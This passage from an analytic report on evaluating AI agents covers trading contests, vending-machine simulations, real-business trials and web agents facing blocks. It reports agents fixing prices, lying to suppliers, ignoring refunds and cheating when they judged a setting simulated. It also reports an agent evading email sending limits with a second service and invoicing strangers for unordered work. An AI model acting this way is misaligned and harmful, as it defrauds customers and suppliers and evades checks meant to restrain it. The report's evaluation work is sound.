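The results of Season 1.5 are less well documented. AIgazine, which is not a strong source, reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 won with a gain of 12.11% over two weeks and that most of the other models lost money. Even if the report is right, a winner's return exaggerates its skill, because the luckiest of eight equally good traders will typically finish about 1.4 standard deviations above the average.

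### Small accounts and days that happen once

Anyone can repeat a replay of past prices, but those prices never respond to the agent. Live prices can, though a $10,000 account is unlikely to move them. Claude's purchase of 0.62 bitcoins was large for its account, but it was only about 0.01% of what the exchange's customers traded in the same contract in an average four-hour period, which was about 5,000 bitcoins' worth.

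Nof1 gave other traders an unusual opportunity to exploit the models by publishing their prompts, which included the prices at which the models planned to cut their losses. A trader could in principle have pushed the market to one of those prices and profited from the forced sale. But moving the price of bitcoin to trigger a $67,000 sale would probably cost far more than it earned. The same information about a $67 million position would be much more valuable, so the safety of a small account doesn't show that a large one would be safe.

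Trading with a small account also can't show the strategy's capacity or the combined effect of many agents placing the same orders. Many such agents may already be trading. Wang cites a six-month record by Barton and colleagues of thousands of agents that trade with their users' money.

Luck is a more immediate problem for live trials, because each trading day happens only once. The standard error in Wang's runs, 7.2 percentage points a year, corresponds to about 3.2 points over 50 trading days. If the portfolios in *LiveTradeBench* were about as variable, a model would have had to beat its expected return by more than six points to show skill. In stocks, the best and worst of the 21 models were only 4.5 points apart. Running several copies of each model would reduce the effect of random variation in its answers, but all the copies would still trade on the same 50 days. A model released next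 year could trade those days only in a replay.

A much larger account would move prices, but nobody could measure by how much, because the trading day can't be rerun without the account's orders. An interactive simulation can run the same day with and without the agent, but Xu and colleagues point out that the simulated price responses need to be checked against real trades of a similar size.

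## Running a business: a simulation, a contest and real customers

Suppliers and customers react even to a vending machine business, whereas a $10,000 trading account may be too small to move a market. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had language models run small businesses in three settings. In the first, simulated suppliers bargain and simulated customers respond to prices. In the second, rival agents also sell at the same location. In the third, the customers are real people. In a September 2026 test, the models ended with 22% less money on average when they had rivals than when they sold alone. In a test with real customers that December, all 15 businesses lost money, though reactions to them were probably not the main cause.

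### One vending machine for a simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make money. The instructions tell the agent that only its final bank balance counts.

The agent starts by searching the internet for wholesalers and emailing them to order stock. New emails arrive overnight. Deliveries go to a storage room, and the agent uses software tools to move the goods into the machine. How much customers buy depends on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the bank within a day, but the agent has to collect the cash itself. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

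Honest suppliers try to get as much as they can from the agent. Others quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then switch to a worse one. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs added these problems after running real vending machines.

The suppliers' behaviour can greatly affect the score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". With a fixed price list and honest suppliers, the two models would probably have looked much more alike.

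A low score can have other causes, because the benchmark also tests whether an agent can stay organized for a year. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning, perhaps because it then ran out of memory less often.

GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs (margin of error about $1,100), followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (margin of error about $2,100). According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. That is about four times Astra's balance, but it is an estimate, not the result of a person running the machine for a year.

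The balance excludes the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts this cost at $810 a year for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, whose balance averaged $14,428. Subtracting these costs cuts Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

### Three agents at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run their own vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, as in the invented pricing example at the start. Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above its competitors' and kept it there even when sales stopped, on the grounds that its brand was "premium".

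In September 2026, Andon Labs ran three new models six times each on their own and then put them together in four arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

GPT-6 Sol stayed first and won three of the four games. Someone who chose a model from the solo results would have picked the winner but overestimated its advantage, because the gap between the highest and lowest balances halved from about $5,200 to $2,600. Grok and Opus swapped places, but they finished within $200 of each other in the arena, so the swap means little.

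Four games are too few to say much about the size of the falls. The three wins are also weak evidence on their own, because if the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of the four games a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's large lead in the solo runs is better evidence that it is the strongest of the three.

It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from rivals' reactions. Two extra machines would take some of an agent's customers even if their prices never changed. If three equally good agents had split the customers of a single machine, each would have lost about two thirds of its sales. The average balance fell by much less, so the arena may have more customers, or an agent working alone may leave much of the demand unmet. Running the same games against machines with fixed prices would separate the effect of sharing customers from that of rivals' responses.

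Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619. But GPT-5.6 Sol won when the two met in an earlier arena contest, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead credits Opus 5 with the highest balance in that contest, but the $11,182 it reports is the model's solo average on Andon Labs' leaderboard. The two solo averages were close enough that luck could explain the reversal. Still, an arena score always depends on the rivals, so GPT-6 Sol's $10,530 against Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 could have been quite different against two other models.

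### Price-fixing among the agents

The invented seller at the start of the report earned more by raising its price to $2.10 if its rival followed. Agents in the arena can try to arrange this by email. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed with its competitors to fix prices and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. If a drink costs the agent $1.00 and normally sells for $2.00, that increase raises the profit on each sale by 68%. Customers will buy fewer drinks, but they can't find a cheaper seller if every seller joins in.

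Such agreements are unstable because each member can gain by breaking them. In the invented market, two sellers who both charge $2.10 earn $30 a day each. If one drops its price to $2.00, it gets all 100 customers and earns $50 until the other responds. In the summer contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games and broke 11 truces. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, the third model, broke one.

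Models vary a lot in their willingness to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena games in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times in the September tests and rejected it every time.

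Colluding did not reliably help an agent win. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. A cartel may raise every member's balance without changing who comes first, and a rival that stays out can benefit by undercutting its members. Collusion is therefore a bigger problem for readers who use balances to forecast profit than for those who only want to know which model came first.

### Lies that brought discounts

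Agents also lied to suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

Claude World describes an earlier case in which Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by lying to a supplier. It said it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, but it had bought from competitors and placed only one more order with the supplier.

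Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its working memory when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes, which are common because models often misremember prices. The rule probably also misses some lies, since a model can invent a number without writing that down.

A model can score high without lying. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average of any model, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. GPT-6 Sol came second and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. We can't tell how much Sol gained by lying, because the two models differ in many other ways.

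### What the simulation punishes

Suppliers in the simulation will take thousands of dollars from an agent that trusts them too easily. Dishonest agents seem to be penalized much less. The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's invented price apparently hadn't checked it. Agents in the summer arena games could write to management, but every message got the same automatic reply, and management never intervened.

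Refunds are another example. Over six arena games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' refund emails would save money and carry no clear penalty. A real customer could dispute the card payment with the bank or tell other people to avoid the machine. But the saving was small. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 per game, roughly 1% of a $10,000 balance, and GPT-5.6 Sol still won.

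If an agent breaks a truce, its rivals can punish it with a price war, and Opus 4.8 often threatened one, but no such threat protects the customers. The arena has a tool for reporting another agent's unfair behaviour, but Opus 4.8 noted in one run that the rules did not flag price coordination as forbidden, and it went ahead with the coordination. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors to fix prices, and people can go to prison for them. Opus 5 once recognized that price-fixing could violate this law, but later proposed price floors and splitting up products between sellers.

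Real suppliers and regulators don't catch all dishonesty either. A wholesaler usually can't see what a competitor has quoted, and buyers have presumably long bluffed about this. Investigators may never notice two vending machine operators who agree on the price of a Coke. So some of the dishonest profits in the simulation might also be possible in practice.

What matters is the chance of being caught and the cost when it happens. Suppose an agent buys 3,000 cans a year and a fake quote saves it 35 cents on each, or $1,050. If the supplier finds out, the agent gets no discount and loses $3,000 in profit while it looks for someone else to sell to it. The lie then pays only if the chance of discovery is below

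1,050 / (1,050 + 3,000) ≈ 26%.

A lie always benefits the agent if nobody in the simulation ever checks it. A real business would also deal with the same suppliers year after year, while each simulated year starts with suppliers who know nothing about the agent's earlier lies.

A final balance therefore probably overstates what a dishonest agent would earn by more than it does for an honest one, so no single deduction can correct every model's score. Andon Labs helps by publishing examples of misconduct alongside the scores, but readers still can't tell how much of Opus 5.5's $9,235 came from invented quotes. Rerunning the same year with suppliers who ask for proof of a competing offer would give a better estimate.

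### Project Vend: customers who bargain back

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in its first phase, in spring 2025. Employees talked Claudius into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

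Anthropic thought a lack of suitable tools was a likely reason for these failures. In the second phase, Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, better stock records and improved web search. Another agent acted as its chief executive, and a third, called Clothius, handled merchandise. The shop did much better and had few loss-making weeks. But Claudius also ran on newer models by then, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement.

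The customers still found weaknesses. In a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, which Futurism also covered, journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The journalists adapted to the agent, trying one argument after another and using whatever worked, which made them a much harder test than a simulated customer who demands a refund.

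However, office workers who know that an AI runs the shop are not typical customers either. Many of them enjoy trying to trick it, and journalists had a story to write. An ordinary shopper may not argue for long about the price of a drink. These trials are better evidence that people can exploit an agent than of how much an average shop would lose that way.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That figure does not show whether the machines made a profit. The agents also depended on people for physical work such as restocking, which Andon Labs did for a fee when an agent asked.

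### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, lets agents invent their own businesses and sell to the public. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website and email. The agents could contact only potential customers who had approached them first. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

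The businesses opened on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours. They made 12 sales, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything, but an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models. According to Faisal, Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising. It would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule too literally.

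Fable was the only model that sold steadily, but across its five businesses it took in only about 41 cents for every dollar it spent, compared with about 9 cents for Neon. Fable's highest-revenue business, which printed funeral programmes at short notice, took in $338. It also had the largest loss of the 15 businesses, at $503, so it must have spent about $840.

The ranking is uncertain because each model had only five businesses. The difference between Astra's and Fable's average losses is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. Astra's advantage over Neon is more convincing, at about three standard errors, but it mostly reflects how little Astra spent. Fable's 11 sales are probably a better guide than the average losses to which model might eventually build a profitable company.

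These losses also exclude the cost of running the models, which can be large. In a similar experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on real transactions, and earned nothing. Email providers blocked one of the agents for sending too many messages.

### Did the environment's reactions cause the losses?

Most of the real customers in MMM-Bench seem to have reacted by not buying anything. In Vending-Bench, the simulation automatically supplies customers to an agent that stocks popular drinks at a reasonable price. On the internet, a new business has to pay to be noticed, and all 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google Ads. Agents would score too high in a simulation that leaves out the search for customers, even if its suppliers, rivals and shoppers reacted as real ones do.

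According to Faisal, 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, roughly $1,650 in revenue. Fable would still have made a small loss, because it spent about $1,710. The comparison is rough because the typical business has presumably been open for longer than three days.

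No one has reported how people would do under the same rules with the same $1,000. New businesses often lose money at first, so 15 losses in 77 hours may not show that agents are worse than people at starting one. Andon Labs concluded that the models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The results support the first claim for these businesses over these three days. They are weaker evidence that the models are getting close, because a business that loses $200 in three days may soon find customers or may never find any.

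The simulated and real balances also can't be subtracted from one another to get an implementation shortfall. Perold's measure applies to the same decisions on paper and in the market, while these tests involve different decisions:

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Arena | MMM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can react | Simulated suppliers and customers | The same, plus rival agents | Real customers and companies |
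| Business | Vending machine | Vending machine | Any that fits the rules |
| Length | One simulated year | One simulated year | 77 real hours |
| Models | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Opus 5.5 and others | The same three in September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon |

The difference in length alone makes a large gap likely. GPT-6 Astra's simulated profit of about $15,000 averages $41 a day, or about $132 in 77 hours. The agent would probably earn less than that at the start of the simulated year, when its machine is empty and it has to wait for its first delivery. The contest also took place during the December holiday season, which helps a business that sells visits from Santa and may hurt others.

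The comparison between solo runs and the arena is much better, because the models and the type of business stayed the same. A similarly close comparison with reality would need one model to run the same shop in simulation and in real life. Andon Labs may be working towards this, since AI Engineer (2026) reports that its co-founder Lukas Petersson wants to turn the records of real cafes and stores into repeatable tests.

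Even then, the agent might behave differently in a simulation and in a real business. Models in Vending-Bench often realize they are in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. In MMM-Bench, the newer Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Neon entered false ones twice. These examples involve different models and situations, so they don't show that Claude is more honest with real people. But if an agent cheats only when it thinks nobody can get hurt, its simulated balance includes money it wouldn't try to make in a real shop.

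## Refused access: bookmakers and websites

A company can end an agent's whole strategy by closing its account, whereas a customer who doesn't buy means only one lost sale. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, describe a rule for betting on football that made a profit in two simulations, in a trial on paper and with real money. They had to stop using it when bookmakers began refusing their bets.

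### A rule for finding mispriced odds

Odds are the amount a winning bet pays back for each dollar staked. At odds of 2.50, a winning $1 bet pays back $2.50, a profit of $1.50. Odds are fair if they equal one divided by the probability of the result, because the bettor then breaks even on average. Bookmakers usually offer odds a little lower than the fair ones.

Kaunitz and colleagues didn't try to predict matches better than bookmakers do. They took the odds that up to 32 bookmakers offered on a result and calculated

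p = 1 / average odds.

In 479,440 matches from 2005 to 2015, p was a very accurate guide to how often each result happened, once they subtracted about 0.034 for home wins, 0.057 for draws and 0.037 for away wins. These amounts reflect the bookmakers' margin. But a single bookmaker sometimes offers much better odds than the rest, either to attract customers or to balance the bets it has already taken. The rule was to bet whenever

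highest odds > 1 / (p − 0.05).

Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2.50, so p is 0.40. The rule requires odds above 1/0.35, or about 2.86. The estimated chance of a home win is 0.40 − 0.034 = 0.366, so if one bookmaker offers 2.90, each dollar staked returns 0.366 × 2.90, or about $1.06, on average.

| Test | Period | Bets | Profit at $50 a bet | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, final odds before the match | January 2005–June 2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% |
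| Simulation, odds one to five hours before | September 2015–February 2016 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% |
| Paper trial | March–April 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
| Real money | April–September 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 8.5% |

The long simulation probably overstates the rule's returns somewhat, because the researchers chose 0.05 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.1. The other tests used later matches. Random bets at the highest available odds lost 3.3% in the long simulation, so the rule was clearly picking better bets than chance would.

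In the paper trial, a person checked each recommended bet on the bookmaker's site but staked nothing. About 30% of the odds had already changed by then. When Kaunitz and colleagues removed a random 30% of the bets from their simulation, the strategy still made a profit. The bets that disappear may not be random, though, since a bookmaker has the most reason to correct its biggest mistakes quickly.

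The real bets agree with the simulations but are weak evidence on their own. With 265 bets at these odds, the standard error of the return is about 7 percentage points. The paper bets and real bets combined did better than random betting, but random bets would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The reported return of 8.5% is also slightly odd, because a profit of $957.50 on 265 bets of $50 is a return of 7.2%. Perhaps some of the real bets were smaller than $50.

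### When the bookmakers stopped accepting bets

Within a few months of the first real bets, bookmakers began to inspect the researchers' bets by hand, cap them or refuse them. Betway would take only $10.45 on one bet and Sportingbet only $1.25 on another. At a return of 8.5%, a $50 bet earns $4.25 on average and a $1.25 bet earns 11 cents, which is hardly worth the time, and the researchers gave up.

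Nothing in their account suggests that the rule had stopped finding good odds. The simulations left out the bookmaker's right to decline a bet, and running them on more past matches would not have revealed it. A real two-week trial might have missed it too.

Refusals can also lower the average value of the bets that are accepted. Kaunitz and colleagues point out that bookmakers probably didn't choose at random which bets to limit. If they refused bets at the most generous odds and accepted the rest, the average accepted bet would have been worse than the average simulated bet. Multiplying the simulated profit by the share of bets accepted would then overestimate the actual profit.

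### How often bookmakers restrict customers

Official figures suggest that restrictions are rare among ordinary customers. According to SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions* (2025), the UK Gambling Commission collected data on almost 15 million active accounts and found that bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of them, or 4.31%. They had limited the stakes on 2.68% of these accounts and closed 2.23%, with some accounts in both groups. Of the accounts with limited stakes, 22% could bet less than 1% of the normal maximum and another 36% could bet between 1% and 9% of it.

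Customers who win are more likely to face restrictions. InGame, a gambling news site, reports that 47% of the restricted UK accounts had made a lifetime profit, compared with 25% of all active accounts. Combined with the 4.31% restriction rate, these figures imply that bookmakers restricted about 8% of profitable accounts and 3% of the others.

That 8% is probably much too low for an agent that searches for mispriced odds all day, because many profitable customers have just been lucky. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* contrasts the official rate with the newspaper's survey, in which 31.8% of respondents had faced a restriction in the past year. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey probably bet more seriously than the average account holder, and those with a grievance may be more likely to reply.

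A memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that bookmakers had limited 0.64% of accounts in the state. It also reports that customers were more likely to have low limits if they consistently beat the closing line, which means getting better odds than the final ones before an event starts. Most customers' limits stayed the same over the next six months, even when their record against the closing line changed substantially. The football rule picked odds well above the average, so it would probably have beaten the closing line often and attracted bookmakers' attention even during a losing run.

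Bookmakers told the Massachusetts regulator that they limit bettors to manage risk, not to punish winners, according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Operators Discuss When They Limit Bettors*. BetMGM said it looks for customers who exploit mistakes in the odds, bet in organized groups or concentrate on markets with little money in them. A Fanatics executive said the company considers how people bet rather than their results. The executive said that about half of the customers it limits are losing at the time, and that it does not limit 90% of winners. Limiting people for how they bet is compatible with the regulator's data, because beating the closing line is a way of betting that predicts future winnings. Caesars also looks for bots, so an AI agent might face limits before it has won anything.

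A bookmaker can also learn from good bettors instead of refusing them. The head of Prime Sportsbook told the same meeting that such players "in essence, are working for us", because their bets reveal where the odds are wrong. A bookmaker that does this accepts the bet and then changes its odds, which for the bettor is closer to market impact than to a ban. The same agent could therefore have a large capacity at one bookmaker and almost none at another.

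The law also affects how much access a bettor has. The UK regulator accepts that bookmakers may manage their own liabilities, while SBC News reports that France and Spain don't let them limit individual customers' stakes. In February 2026 Massachusetts approved a rule that bookmakers must notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them and give a specific reason. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that "due to a business decision" will not be enough. Such notices would also help anyone testing a betting agent, who could otherwise only guess whether the agent's winnings, speed or choice of markets had caused the limit.

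### Copied websites and live ones

Benchmarks that run on copied websites, such as *WebArena*, do not block bots, because a copied shop has no owner who wants to keep them out, no real stock for them to buy up and no other customers to protect.

Tests on live websites do involve blocking, and researchers deal with it in different ways.

*An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of them and a version of Claude 56%, while four other agents completed about 30% each. Some developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an older live benchmark. Websites blocking agents explains little of this difference, because Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection against bots. The WebVoyager tasks were much easier. A simple agent that ran a Google search and opened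 a result could complete 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web.

Websites can block agents on a benchmark even if its builders left out protected sites. In February 2026, *Avenir-Web* (2026) reported that websites had blocked 31 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks before its agent could do anything. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had reported a best score of 42.3% on the same benchmark, well below Operator's earlier score. Different software, a different way of grading or more blocking could each explain the lower score, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

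*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live platforms. Each task involved submitting something, such as a purchase, a booking or a job application, and software intercepted the final request so that nothing went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Newer models would probably do better. Sites often blocked the agents, but this was far from the only problem. GPT-5.4 ended many runs early, and several models filled in a form but didn't submit it.

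Blocking also wastes money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 64 browser actions in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute many failures to agents retrying without progress, including at anti-bot checks. Even this benchmark leaves out some refusals, because the shop never receives the order and so can't decline the payment, cancel the purchase or close the account a week later.

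*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 published results on WebVoyager. Three counted a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots, as a failure, and the other eight did not report how CAPTCHAs were handled. Some of the published results also left out tasks. The developers of Browser Use dropped 55 of the 643 tasks as "impossible" and reported a success rate of 89% on the rest. If all 55 had counted as failures, the rate would have been about 81%. According to Akkil and colleagues, many of those 55 tasks were difficult but possible.

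The revised benchmark allows a person to step in at a CAPTCHA and the agent to retry after an outage or a block. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks under these rules, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the original version. Since the rules remove most of the effect of blocking, the lower score probably comes mainly from harder tasks and stricter grading.

Other researchers exclude blocked tasks. *PRO-CUA* (2026) dropped every task on sites with strict anti-bot systems, from both its training data and its test. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) excluded one task because Tripadvisor restricted access.

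| Study | Tasks | Highest success rate | Treatment of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 300 | 61% | Left out strongly protected sites in advance |
| Akkil and colleagues | 535 | 68.6% (one agent tested) | Allowed retries and human help |
| Zhang and colleagues | 153 | 33.3% | Usually counted it as failure |

How often an agent meets defences against bots depends heavily on which sites it visits. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) tested 94 domains and found that 24 limited how fast visitors could send requests. Another nine used a protective filter from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, or from a similar company. The remaining 61 had no significant bot detection. According to the paper, the sample may favour permissive sites. A speed limit is also much less serious than a ban, because an agent that sends few requests may never reach it.

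### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, are disputing whether a shop can use the courts to keep out an agent that its customers have chosen. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026) dates the start of the public dispute to November 2025. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

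Amazon claimed that Perplexity's tool broke computer hacking laws by accessing Amazon's servers. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on the tool and found that Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports. The court agreed with Perplexity on the central question of who is accessing the site, answering that it is the user, not Perplexity, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The judges also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

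Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's agent could therefore continue to shop on Amazon, but the dispute may not be over. The underlying lawsuit was still going on when the ban was lifted in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

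Rijo's conclusion that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar seems too strong, because the ruling concerned a temporary ban and judged only Amazon's chances on the hacking claim. Lifting the order against Perplexity also doesn't require Amazon to make its site work for the agent. For testers, this mainly means that an agent's score on Amazon can change when a court issues an order, even if the agent and the website stay the same.

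### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

Some refusals protect people who never agreed to deal with the agent. In the experiment Bottleneck Labs published in September 2026, seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites.

An agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of strangers' software. It reached its email provider's sending limit, bought a subscription to another service and sent 113 more messages before that service temporarily blocked the account. It then billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. An agent running on Grok 4.5 hit a sending limit after writing to hundreds of job seekers, some of whom had asked it to stop, and it also sent unrequested invoices. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and cancelled the invoices.

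The providers were right to cut these agents off, but a test that scores only revenue would score the block the same as bad luck and reward an agent for getting past it. If one of the strangers had paid, the Qwen agent would have finished with the highest revenue of the seven. MMM-Bench avoided much of this problem by letting agents contact only people who had approached them first.

The experiment also shows why testers should record refusals. All seven agents earned nothing from customers, so their revenue doesn't distinguish an agent that two email providers blocked from one that spent most of its time idle.

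### How to score a refusal

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks, sites block B of them and the agent completes S of the others. A tester can count blocked tasks as failures, which gives S/N, or exclude them, which gives S/(N − B). The blocked rate, B/N, links the two:

S/N = (1 − B/N) × S/(N − B).

The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
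| Tasks attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks blocked | 10 | 40 |
| Tasks completed | 54 | 45 |
| Score with blocks as failures | 54% | 45% |
| Score without blocked tasks | 60% | 75% |

Counting blocks as failures suits someone who needs a flight booked, because a blocked agent leaves them without a ticket. A researcher comparing models may prefer to exclude blocked tasks, but then A and B are scored on different sets of tasks, and B's 60 tasks may have been easier. It would be fairer to compare them only on tasks where neither was blocked. Without any blocking, A would have completed between 54 and 64 tasks and B between 45 and 85, so the data don't show which is more capable.

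Publishing the blocked rate alongside the success rate lets readers calculate the score with blocked attempts included or left out. However, the blocked rate in a test may differ from the rate users face. A tester who visits one shop hundreds of times in a day may trigger defences that an ordinary user would not. A test can also understate blocking, because a site that ignores one test account might start blocking the agent when a million customers use it.

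None of these numbers measures whether the agent behaved well when a site refused it. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own. A test could therefore include tasks in which a site clearly forbids automated access, and give credit to an agent that stops, tells the user why and lets them decide what to do next. An agent that keeps trying should lose credit even if it eventually completes the task. Zhang and colleagues already partly do this. They pass a run if a site blocks it at a permitted final point after the agent has done everything else correctly.

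This credit should be separate from the success rate, because the user still doesn't have the ticket. An agent that reported every website as off limits could score well on a poorly designed access test, much as the agent that did nothing scored well on TAU-bench. Pairing each forbidden task with a similar one on a site that allows agents would expose this.

Cases are hardest when people disagree about whether the refusal is legitimate. An agent that obeys every shop's objection may serve the shop better than its user, and the Ninth Circuit was unwilling, for now, to let Amazon impose that result. But an agent is poorly placed to settle a legal dispute in the middle of a purchase. If it stops and reports the objection, the user can still buy the product themselves, whereas if it continues, the user may lose their account. Until the law is clearer, testers could award or deduct points only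 where the site clearly has the right to refuse, and record disputed cases separately.

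## Simulated customers and negotiators compared with real people

Developers often test agents that handle refunds or negotiate prices by having a second language model play the customer or the other negotiator, because paying people to hold thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that the same agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

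### How τ-bench and τ²-bench work

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used version of this test. It is the benchmark, also written TAU-bench, on which an agent that did nothing once scored surprisingly well. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has four steps:

1. A language model receives hidden instructions about the customer it has to play. In one task it is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money.
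2. The simulated customer opens the conversation. The agent has the company's policy but can't see the instructions, so it has to ask questions.
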